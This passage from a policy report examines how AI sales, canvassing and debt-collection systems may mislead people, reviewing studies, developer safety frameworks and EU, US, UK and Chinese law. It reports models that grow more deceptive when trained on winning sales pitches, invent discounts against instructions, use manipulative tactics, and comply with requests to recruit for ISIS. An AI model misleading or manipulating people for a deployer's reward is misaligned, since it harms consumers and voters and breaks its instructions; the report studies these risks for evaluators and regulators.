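El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The instructions told the models to stick to the facts.

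One of the products was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention what the case was made of. After training on winning pitches, the model praised its "high-quality materials". The model that had also learned from comments described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

The next table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, the rate expected from equal models, and how often GPT-4o judged that a pitch misrepresented the product.

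| Model and training | Extra contests won (points) | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise their sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The 6.3% is a gain in head-to-head contests, not in the number of goods sold. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain wasn't only an artefact of using simulated customers.

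The extra misleading pitches can't explain much of the gain. Even if each one raised its chance of winning a contest from 50% to 100%, three in a thousand would add less than 0.2 points, compared with Llama's gain of 5.9. Qwen became more misleading and hardly sold any better. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, a company could have removed the false pitches and kept nearly all of the extra sales.

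The same training had larger effects on social media posts. Qwen's win rate in contests for engagement rose by 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more engaging, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so more engagement doesn't have to mean more disinformation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with real people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. They also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

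| Change to the AI | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models send the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models learn to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B gets an instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

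Telling models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But it also reduced the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation may run out of good ones.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

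The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. The instruction to make things up didn't increase persuasion, and once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate claims wasn't associated with greater persuasion. They think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product, which also fits the sales pitches.

If so, the condition at the start of this section is too narrow. A deployer can end up misleading people even when it gains nothing by it, because it pays for persuasion and nobody pays for accuracy. It will remove false claims only if they cost more than checking does. Suppose one conversation in a thousand leads to a $5 refund because the AI made something up. The expected loss is half a cent per conversation, so a company that would have to spend a cent to check each one will accept the refunds.

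The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may get more facts right. That would reduce the factual errors that arise as a by-product, but the incentive to lie about a weak product would remain.

### Persuading without false statements

A model can also become more persuasive by choosing which true information to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone who controls information can influence a fully rational listener.

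Suppose a mattress suits 30% of customers, and customers buy it if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. Nobody buys if they learn nothing more, and 30% buy if they all learn whether it suits them. The seller can sell more with an online quiz that recommends the mattress to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the people it doesn't. Out of 100 customers, 60 then get a recommendation, and the mattress suits 30 of them. Customers who get a recommendation therefore have a 50% chance that the mattress suits them, so all 60 buy.

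The trick works even if customers know how the quiz was designed. Half of the buyers still end up with the wrong mattress, so a rule against false statements wouldn't help them much. Most shops also don't publish how their assistants work, and customers who overestimate a quiz's accuracy will do worse than the theory predicts.

Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a small Llama model to change another AI model's opinions. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. The reward depended only on the other model's final opinion and didn't penalise false statements, so the experiment is better evidence that training makes models persuasive than that it keeps them honest.

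### Why many deployers want honest assistants

Ordinary commercial interests keep a lot of selling honest. In the furniture shop, where a lost customer cost $400 in future profit, lying stopped being profitable once 28% of buyers found out. If a lost customer costs $1,000, that break-even point falls to 14%. A shop with a good reputation has even more to lose, because unhappy customers tell their friends and write reviews.

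Businesses also have selfish reasons to want accuracy. A retailer whose assistant invents a silicone watch case has to handle returns, and a bank whose assistant promises a mortgage rate that doesn't exist will anger applicants. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a sales chatbot raised sales without raising returns. Since false claims added so little to the sales of El and Zou's models, a retailer would probably lose little by eliminating such claims.

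AI may also help customers discover a product's flaws sooner. A shopper's own assistant could read a thousand reviews and report that a vacuum cleaner's battery fades after a year. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this would make gloss wear off faster and give the platform a reason to recommend better products. It would work only if the assistant's provider didn't take money from the vacuum cleaner company.

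The company that trains the assistant may have different interests from the shop that uses it. Suppose the company earns $5 for every sale the assistant makes. If the assistant misleads a customer who then returns the product, the company keeps the $5, while the shop pays the refund and loses the customer. The shop could agree to pay only for goods that customers keep for 60 days, which would give the company a reason to avoid lies that customers discover in that time. The company would still profit from lies that customers discover later, such as lies about stain warranties.

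Buyers of persuasion have the least commercial reason to be honest when they need each person only once and the truth comes out late or never. Sellers of useless supplements and some investments fit this description. Fraud gangs have no reputation to protect. Nobody has measured how much paid persuasion falls into this group, so the choice between 2% and 20% in the calculation near the start of the report is still a guess.

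Political campaigns can be in this position too. A voter who learns after an election that a chatbot misled them can't take back their vote the way a shopper can return a vacuum cleaner. A party that expects to fight more elections has some reason to worry about its reputation, much more than a group that exists only to win one referendum.

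## Using the estimate to decide what to test

Nobody can test every AI system that sells, collects debts or canvasses voters, so evaluators have to choose where to start. Demand estimates can help, because they suggest how many people each use will reach and how much deployers would gain by misleading them. One simple way to combine this with the likely harm is to multiply four numbers:

priority score = conversations a year × gain from misleading per conversation × harm per misled person × chance of going unnoticed

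The gain is a proxy for how often deployers will mislead people, which nobody knows. The last number is the chance that no customer, journalist or regulator would expose the problem without a test. A test adds little if complaints would soon reveal the problem anyway.

### A shop assistant, a debt collector and a canvassing bot

All the inputs in this table are invented. The scores use conversations in millions, gain in cents and harm in dollars, and they are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

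| | Shop assistant | Debt collector | Political canvassing bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 700 million | 40 million | 5 million |
| Gain from misleading per conversation | 1 cent | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Harm per misled person | $5 | $50 | $20 |
| Chance of going unnoticed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Priority score | 2,100 | 4,000 | 1,800 |

The number of shop conversations is loosely based on the wage estimate. American employers pay retail salespersons about $36 billion a year to persuade customers, which would buy 7.2 billion conversations at $5 each. The table includes about a tenth of them, on the assumption that AI takes over that share.

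The debt collector's $50 is for someone who hears a false threat of arrest, pays the lender and then misses the rent. Borrowers complain about such threats and lenders often record calls, so the chance that a threat goes unnoticed is low.

The canvassing bot's $20 is the most speculative number. It assumes that a lie changes the vote of one in five people who hear it, that each changed vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, and that the wrong result costs the public $1 billion:

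0.2 × 0.0000001 × $1,000,000,000 = $20

The debt collector comes first, but changing a single input can put either of the others ahead.

| Change | Shop assistant | Debt collector | Canvassing bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | **4,000** | 1,800 |
| Shops hold seven times as many conversations | **14,700** | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| The wrong election result costs $5 billion | 2,100 | 4,000 | **9,000** |
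| A regulator starts sampling debt calls, which halves the chance of going unnoticed | **2,100** | 2,000 | 1,800 |

These changes are all plausible. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 98% price cut would produce sevenfold growth, and $5 billion is a small amount for a national government to waste.

If each input could be three times too high or too low, the score could be off by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the score would still often be off by a factor of nine. An evaluator should therefore treat the three scores in the first table as a tie. The score is more useful for spotting uses that are hundreds of times more or less important than others, and for showing which input to research next. That input is probably the number of conversations for the shop assistant and the harm for the canvassing bot.

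The formula also gives zero when a deployer gains nothing by misleading people, which is too low. Models that learn to persuade can become less accurate as a by-product, so the formula should use a small positive number even for an honest deployer. If two uses have similar scores, it makes sense to start with the one that is easier to test, such as a shop assistant that anyone can try for free rather than a debt collector that only talks to people in arrears.

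### Ability, habit and incentive

Tests of AI persuasion can measure whether a model can change people's minds, whether it misleads them without being asked, or whether it misleads them when a deployer's instructions or payments reward it. A model may do one of these without doing the others. For example, a very persuasive model may be truthful, and a model that is normally honest may start inventing discounts once it has a sales target.

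Akbulut and colleagues measured how well Gemini 3 Pro could sway people on public policy, finance and health, with participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance studies, people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with the model, which argued for one fund, or read cards that favoured one. Afterwards they could change the split and stake a small bonus on it. In some chats the model was instructed to manipulate people, and in others it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive them.

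On public policy, the model was more persuasive than the cards both with and without manipulative instructions, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In finance, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing preferences but did not reverse significantly more of them. In health, it reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the other version did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because results varied by topic and country, a test of political persuasion in Britain is weak evidence of how an AI debt collector would influence people in India.

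The same researchers used another language model to search the replies in the public policy chats for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the hidden goal. At the 8.8% rate, 37% of five-reply chats would contain at least one such tactic if replies were independent.

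The model was still trying to win people over to one side, so the 8.8% figure doesn't measure completely unprompted manipulation. To measure that, an evaluator would have to give the model no side to argue for. DarkBench, an earlier benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues review, comes closer by looking for design tricks such as flattering users or trying to keep them chatting.

Other tests check whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things on request. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which prompts models to argue for things like conspiracy theories and terrorism. It counts attempts, whether or not they would convince anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied when asked to persuade a user to join ISIS.

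A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried on only 35% of the same topics. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the result shows that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor, so evaluators have to repeat the test with each release.

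### Testing whether rewards cause misleading

The priority score depends most on the effect of a deployer's incentives, which evaluators seem to have studied least. The closest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who varied an assistant's instructions in a bookshop experiment, and from El and Zou, who trained models on winning sales pitches.

A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. An evaluator could take a product catalogue that includes items with known flaws and give it to one model with three sets of instructions: help the customer, sell as much as possible, or earn a $5 commission on one brand. The evaluator would then count false statements and check whether the assistant mentioned the flaws when they mattered to the customer.

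To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in misleading conversations from 2% to 4%, a test would need about 1,140 conversations per set of instructions. With simulated customers, the 3,420 conversations for three sets would cost about $205 at the $0.06 per conversation that Tannenbaum reports for the sales agent Javo, plus the cost of checking them. Real participants would cost thousands of dollars, but they are needed to find out whether anyone believes the false statements.

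Simulated customers can also distort what the model says. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in chats with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the two groups behave differently. A sensible compromise is to run most of the conversations with simulated customers and repeat a few hundred with people.

Javo's training shows why the test should cover the finished product as well as the underlying model. Tannenbaum started with an open model and trained it to prefer replies that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy. He also used 34,000 examples to teach it, among other things, not to invent discounts or make claims that weren't in the catalogue. In the field trial, returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits he had set in advance.

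This is a better safety check than most sales studies include, though the company that sells Javo ran it. A filter also checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so the trial doesn't show how honest the model would be without one. Tannenbaum trained a version of Javo without the 34,000 examples to compare the two on sales benchmarks. Counting each version's false claims with the filter off would show how much sales training encourages the model to mislead customers, and how much of that effect the extra examples undo.

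### Benchmarks that reward the sale

Most tests of AI salespeople measure how well the AI sells. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SalesLLM, a benchmark with 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English. The model being tested tries to sell a consumer product or financial service to a simulated customer, who may be cooperative, determined to say no, or somewhere in between.

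Half of the score measures the customer's interest at the end, from 2 for insulting the seller to 10 for clearly intending to buy. For the other half, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the seller won a commitment, agreed on a next step, found out what the customer needed and dealt with objections.

Neither half of the score measures honesty directly. Suppose a customer wants a quiet vacuum cleaner and the only one for sale is loud. If the seller admits this, the customer might end with "no intention" to buy, which scores 6, and the sales rating might be 4, for an overall score of 5. If the seller says the machine is quiet and the customer believes it, the score might be 10 for intention and 8 for selling, or 9 overall. Training a model to raise this score would therefore reward the lie.

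Su and colleagues report that the models sometimes offered discounts that weren't in their product information to win a sale, despite explicit instructions to use only that information. They treat this as a problem for the benchmark's reliability, but it is also evidence that a sales goal can lead models to mislead people against their instructions. A simple improvement would be to report the number of such inventions next to every sales score.

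SalesLLM's rankings also depend on which model plays the customer. Su and colleagues tested 15 models with two simulated customers, one played by GPT-4o and one by CustomerLM, a small model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The models' scores with the two customers had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese but only 0.24 in English, which could easily arise by chance with 15 models. In English, Doubao-1.5-pro came second with the GPT-4o customer and eleventh with CustomerLM.

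The benchmark's scores agree well with human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.86. But the human raters read transcripts of the same simulated conversations, so their agreement shows that the scoring is reasonable, not that real customers would have reacted the same way.

The choice of simulated customer can hide how manipulation puts customers off. In one conversation, a customer simulated by CustomerLM asked for time to think, and Doubao responded with a limited-time discount, claims about other buyers and warnings of scarcity. The customer went from politely putting off the decision to refusing outright, whereas GPT-4o tends to stay polite under such pressure when it plays the customer. A company that tested its assistant only on GPT-4o might conclude that pestering people is harmless.

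SmartSalesBench, another sales benchmark, has twelve types of resistant buyer and fifteen smartphones, according to Tannenbaum. Its conversations run for up to twenty turns. Resistant buyers make the test harder, but they are still simulated. For an evaluator concerned about manipulation, a high score on either benchmark is mainly a reason to check how the model achieved it.

### What developers have committed to testing

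The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, tracked persuasion as a main risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas and no longer includes persuasion. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

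OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and by investigating misuse. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and one of the critics quoted by Fortune (2025), pointed out that the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters for persuasion because a company would use fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, to turn a general chatbot into one specialised in sales.

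Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

OpenAI (2026) does address manipulation in a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for manipulation, though it does for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It argues that monitoring models after release is often a better defence than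 testing them beforehand.

This argument is reasonable when applied to influence operations, where a suspicious pattern across many accounts may reveal more than any single message. It is weaker for commerce, because chat logs don't show whether a hotel has only four rooms left, while a test can set the number of rooms in advance.

Google added manipulation to its framework a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical capability level for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. This is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company also told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) has since confirmed that it bases its tests of models such as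 Gemini 3 Pro on the methods of Akbulut and colleagues.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. It too calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft for such models, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. In April 2026 Google introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

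Google tests for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to the subject, including testing by outsiders. But the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough to support a commitment. By contrast, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, have to assess their most capable models for four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the code includes because distorting the beliefs of large populations could undermine democracy and fundamental rights.

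Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. This makes manipulation hard to test for before a model is released, because causing participants real harm would be unethical. They use small stakes instead, and also count manipulative tactics that may do no measurable harm.

None of these policies is designed for an AI shop assistant that misleads people a little at a time. One of OpenAI's examples of severe harm is a single incident that causes $1 billion in losses. An assistant that cheated 100 million shoppers out of $5 each would cause half that loss, spread over 100 million incidents. Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model, but a retailer that rewards its assistant for pushing the most expensive mattress may be an ordinary paying customer.

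### Whether rare, severe uses should come first

Developers have a good reason to concentrate on severe harm. A lie about a mattress costs someone money, but fraud can take a person's life savings, and a lie that decides an election affects a whole country. On this view, ranking uses by number of conversations would waste effort on trivial cases.

The score already includes the size of the harm, but it works badly for fraud. A fraudster who makes $50 per conversation gains 5,000 times as much from misleading people as the shop does. But if the shop misleads people in 2% of conversations, the fraudster can't do so 5,000 times as often. For fraud, it is better to replace the gain with the share of conversations that are deceptive, which is close to 100%, and estimate the total loss.

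Suppose fraudsters use AI in 2 million conversations a year and take an average of $50 per conversation, with most people losing nothing and a few losing thousands. The total loss is $100 million. If shop assistants mislead people in 2% of 700 million conversations and cost each of them $5, the loss is $70 million. At 3%, it is $105 million. These numbers are also invented, but they show that common, minor harm can add up to as much as rare, severe harm. Dollar totals understate the harm from fraud, since one person losing $5,000 is worse than a thousand people losing $5 each.

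The two problems also call for different tests. Fraud gangs won't submit their bots for inspection, so a developer has to check whether its model refuses to help them, as the Attempt to Persuade Eval does for extremist recruitment. A model that refuses now may not refuse later, because further training can remove its safeguards. A shop's AI assistant needs to be tested with the shop's own instructions and catalogue, since the underlying model may behave well without them.

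An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore reserve a fixed share for testing fraud and political influence, whatever their scores, and use the ranking to divide the rest. The fixed share should include tests on political topics with real people, because Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between policy, finance and health, so a model that is honest with shoppers may not be honest in a political campaign.

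Problems in common uses are easier to find, though, and quicker to fix. If an assistant misleads 2% of shoppers, 300 test conversations should include about six examples, and the shop can change the assistant's instructions the same week. A model's role in a secret influence campaign may not become clear until after the vote, when the test results can only help people prepare for the next election.

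## Regulating persuasive systems in use

A shop that lies to customers through an AI assistant breaks the same consumer laws as one that lies through its staff. The legal case is harder when the assistant misleads people without saying anything false, or when it costs each customer only a few dollars. AI-specific laws do less about these harder cases than their headlines suggest.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

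Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

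3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.

4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The guidelines cover systems that learn deceptive techniques in training because deception improves their performance, which is roughly what happened to the sales models El and Zou trained. But a model that only gets facts wrong may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it isn't meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections. It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that becomes less accurate as a by-product of learning to persuade.

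Article 5 excludes most commercial cases because it requires significant harm. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. An assistant that costs 100 million shoppers $5 each would therefore probably not break Article 5, even though the total is $500 million.

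A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Heavy debt can count as such a situation, so the ban is more likely to apply to an AI debt collector that frightens people into missing their rent than to an AI shop assistant. Loneliness doesn't count, although exploiting it could still fall under the main ban.

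Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. It says that the bans don't cover lawful persuasion and that advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Its examples of manipulation include a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. That system would be banned only if the harm were significant.

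### What European sellers must disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Deployers must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. None of these duties requires anyone to tell a shopper who is paying for a recommendation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the AI Act's obligations for customer service chatbots as minimal unless the chatbots are explicitly manipulative.

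The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much more useful for ordinary selling. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise take, such as buying a product or entering a shop. It doesn't require intent or significant harm. Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can be a misleading omission, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how the seller presents it.

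The directive also blacklists certain practices as always unfair, including providing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking.

Consumer law doesn't apply to political canvassing, because a voter isn't buying anything. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry labels that include the sponsor's name.

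### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing bans and add rules on manipulative design, influencers, addictive features and personalisation. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the legal scholar Christoph Busch called the proposal the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years.

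It is still a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states have yet to negotiate. Under the timetable cited in Busch and colleagues' article, it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the act would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already has a similar ban, but it excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive or by data protection law, and it doesn't apply to retailers that sell only their own goods. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface. The Commission could also add design tricks to the blacklist without passing a new law.

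For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The article on advertising bans ads based on profiling only if the trader uses sensitive data, such as health records, or is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. By contrast, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities.

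Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes purchases for people. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, consumers would have to choose whether to approve every purchase, approve only certain kinds, or let the software buy on its own. A duty to provide information is meant to stop these shopping agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to serve the shopper but actually work for a seller.

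A chatbot that recommends products but can't buy them may fall outside these two articles, because the proposal defines an automated system as software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects. Article 10 could still apply to it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), four legal scholars left open how well the proposal protects consumers who use AI agents.

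### Deception law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under a law that predates computers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh the injury.

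The FTC has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. It could therefore act against an AI assistant that costs 100 million shoppers $5 each, a case the EU's AI Act probably would not cover.

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the site presented its rankings as objective while selling higher positions to lenders. LendEDU settled for $350,000. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied the same principle to chatbots, writing that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering an AI's answer. The post isn't a rule, but its reasoning follows from the older cases.

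Penalties are the weak point in FTC enforcement. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use its usual legal route to recover consumers' money. It can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from companies that break a specific rule or an earlier order, but generally not for a first deception that no rule covers. The risk of being caught once does little to deter a company that expects only an order to stop.

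State laws on bots mostly require disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned using undisclosed bots on large websites to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Maine requires a business to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might mistake it for a person. In Utah, many businesses have to disclose one only if the customer asks.

California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Both laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. California's law, SB 243, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law covers chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, such as a typical shop's chatbot.

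They would also have little effect on the companions in Barnes's pessimistic scenario, which promote brands for money. A user can know that a companion is a machine without knowing that a cosmetics company is paying for the promotion. The FTC's general ban on deception is a better tool against undisclosed payments.

Most of the prominent cases against companion apps concern harm to vulnerable users. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death lawsuits and a €5 million Italian data protection fine for Replika. Three organisations complained to the FTC about Replika in January 2025, alleging fake testimonials and manipulative attempts to sell upgrades.

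### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading and aggressive selling. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of global turnover without going to court first.

In March 2026 the CMA published non-binding guidance on AI agents, which confirms that a business is as responsible for its AI agents as for its human ones, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA expects businesses to disclose the use of AI clearly, test and monitor their agents, and fix problems promptly. A CMA research paper published the same day warned that AI agents could increase the risk from manipulative design, as Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) notes.

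The CMA has acted against older versions of these tricks. The law firm Ashurst lists cases against mattress companies for countdown timers, hotel platforms for claims that rooms were running out, and an online retailer for phrases such as "In high demand". An AI seller can make all three kinds of claim, and an investigator would check them the same way, by finding out how many mattresses or rooms were actually available.

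China regulates algorithms more directly. Since March 2022 it has barred recommendation services from using algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and has required them to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Online advertisements, including paid search results, must be recognisable as advertisements. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that went further, prohibiting the use of algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. That wording doesn't require significant harm, but "unreasonable" gives officials wide discretion.

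### A shopping assistant paid to favour one brand

The earlier shopper wants a quiet vacuum cleaner, but suppose the retailer earns $5 each time its assistant sells the loud model with strong suction. The table shows how the rules probably apply to several ways the assistant could sell it.

| What the assistant does | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the loud model is quiet | Banned | Banned | Banned |
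| Lists the model first because of the fee, without saying so | Banned | Deceptive if shoppers would assume the ranking is impartial | Probably a misleading omission |
| Labels the model "Sponsored" but never mentions the noise | Possibly a misleading omission | Possibly deceptive | Possibly a misleading omission |
| Labels the model, then asks only about suction and writes more about it than about its rivals | Open | Open | Open |
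| Passes itself off as a person | Banned | Depends on the state and on whether it misleads buyers | Probably misleading |

Article 5 of the AI Act hardly applies here, because it requires actual or likely significant harm, and buying a noisy vacuum cleaner is unlikely to cause that. Nearly all the relevant rules come from older consumer laws.

The case in the third row is stronger than it looks. The shopper has said that noise matters, so a regulator could argue that the noise level is the information they needed. A seller using a printed advertisement could reply that it didn't know what each reader cared about, but it can't say that when a chat log records the shopper's concern.

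The fourth row is harder because every statement is true, the label is visible and the shopper does like strong suction. A regulator would have to show that the choice of questions was likely to change an average shopper's decision, which probably requires an experiment comparing those questions with a neutral set. The general ban in the Digital Fairness Act would make such a case easier to bring, but someone would still have to prove that the assistant was likely to manipulate people.

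Another question is who is liable. The retailer is clearly responsible to its own customers. An outside company that supplies the assistant and takes a share of each sale also has a reason to push shoppers to buy. CMS's *AI shopping agents* suggests that suppliers paid this way might add false countdown timers or popularity claims when asking a shopper to approve a purchase, which could break UK law. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both providers and deployers, but consumer law focuses on the business trading with the consumer, which may not be the company that trained the model.

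### When forced disclosure helps buyers

All these laws rely heavily on disclosure. Paul Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) explains why sellers may voluntarily disclose even unflattering facts, and why this sometimes fails.

Suppose five vacuum cleaners have batteries that last one, two, three, four and five years. Each seller knows how long its own battery lasts and can either prove it for free or stay silent. Buyers will pay $40 for each year they expect a battery to last. If no seller discloses, buyers expect the average of three years and pay $120 for any of the five.

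The sellers of the four-year and five-year batteries can do better by disclosing how long their batteries last. Buyers then assume that an undisclosed battery lasts one, two or three years, an average of two, so the three-year seller discloses too. The two-year seller follows, because buyers would now expect an undisclosed battery to last 1.5 years. Only the one-year seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its battery is the worst, so a law requiring disclosure would change nothing.

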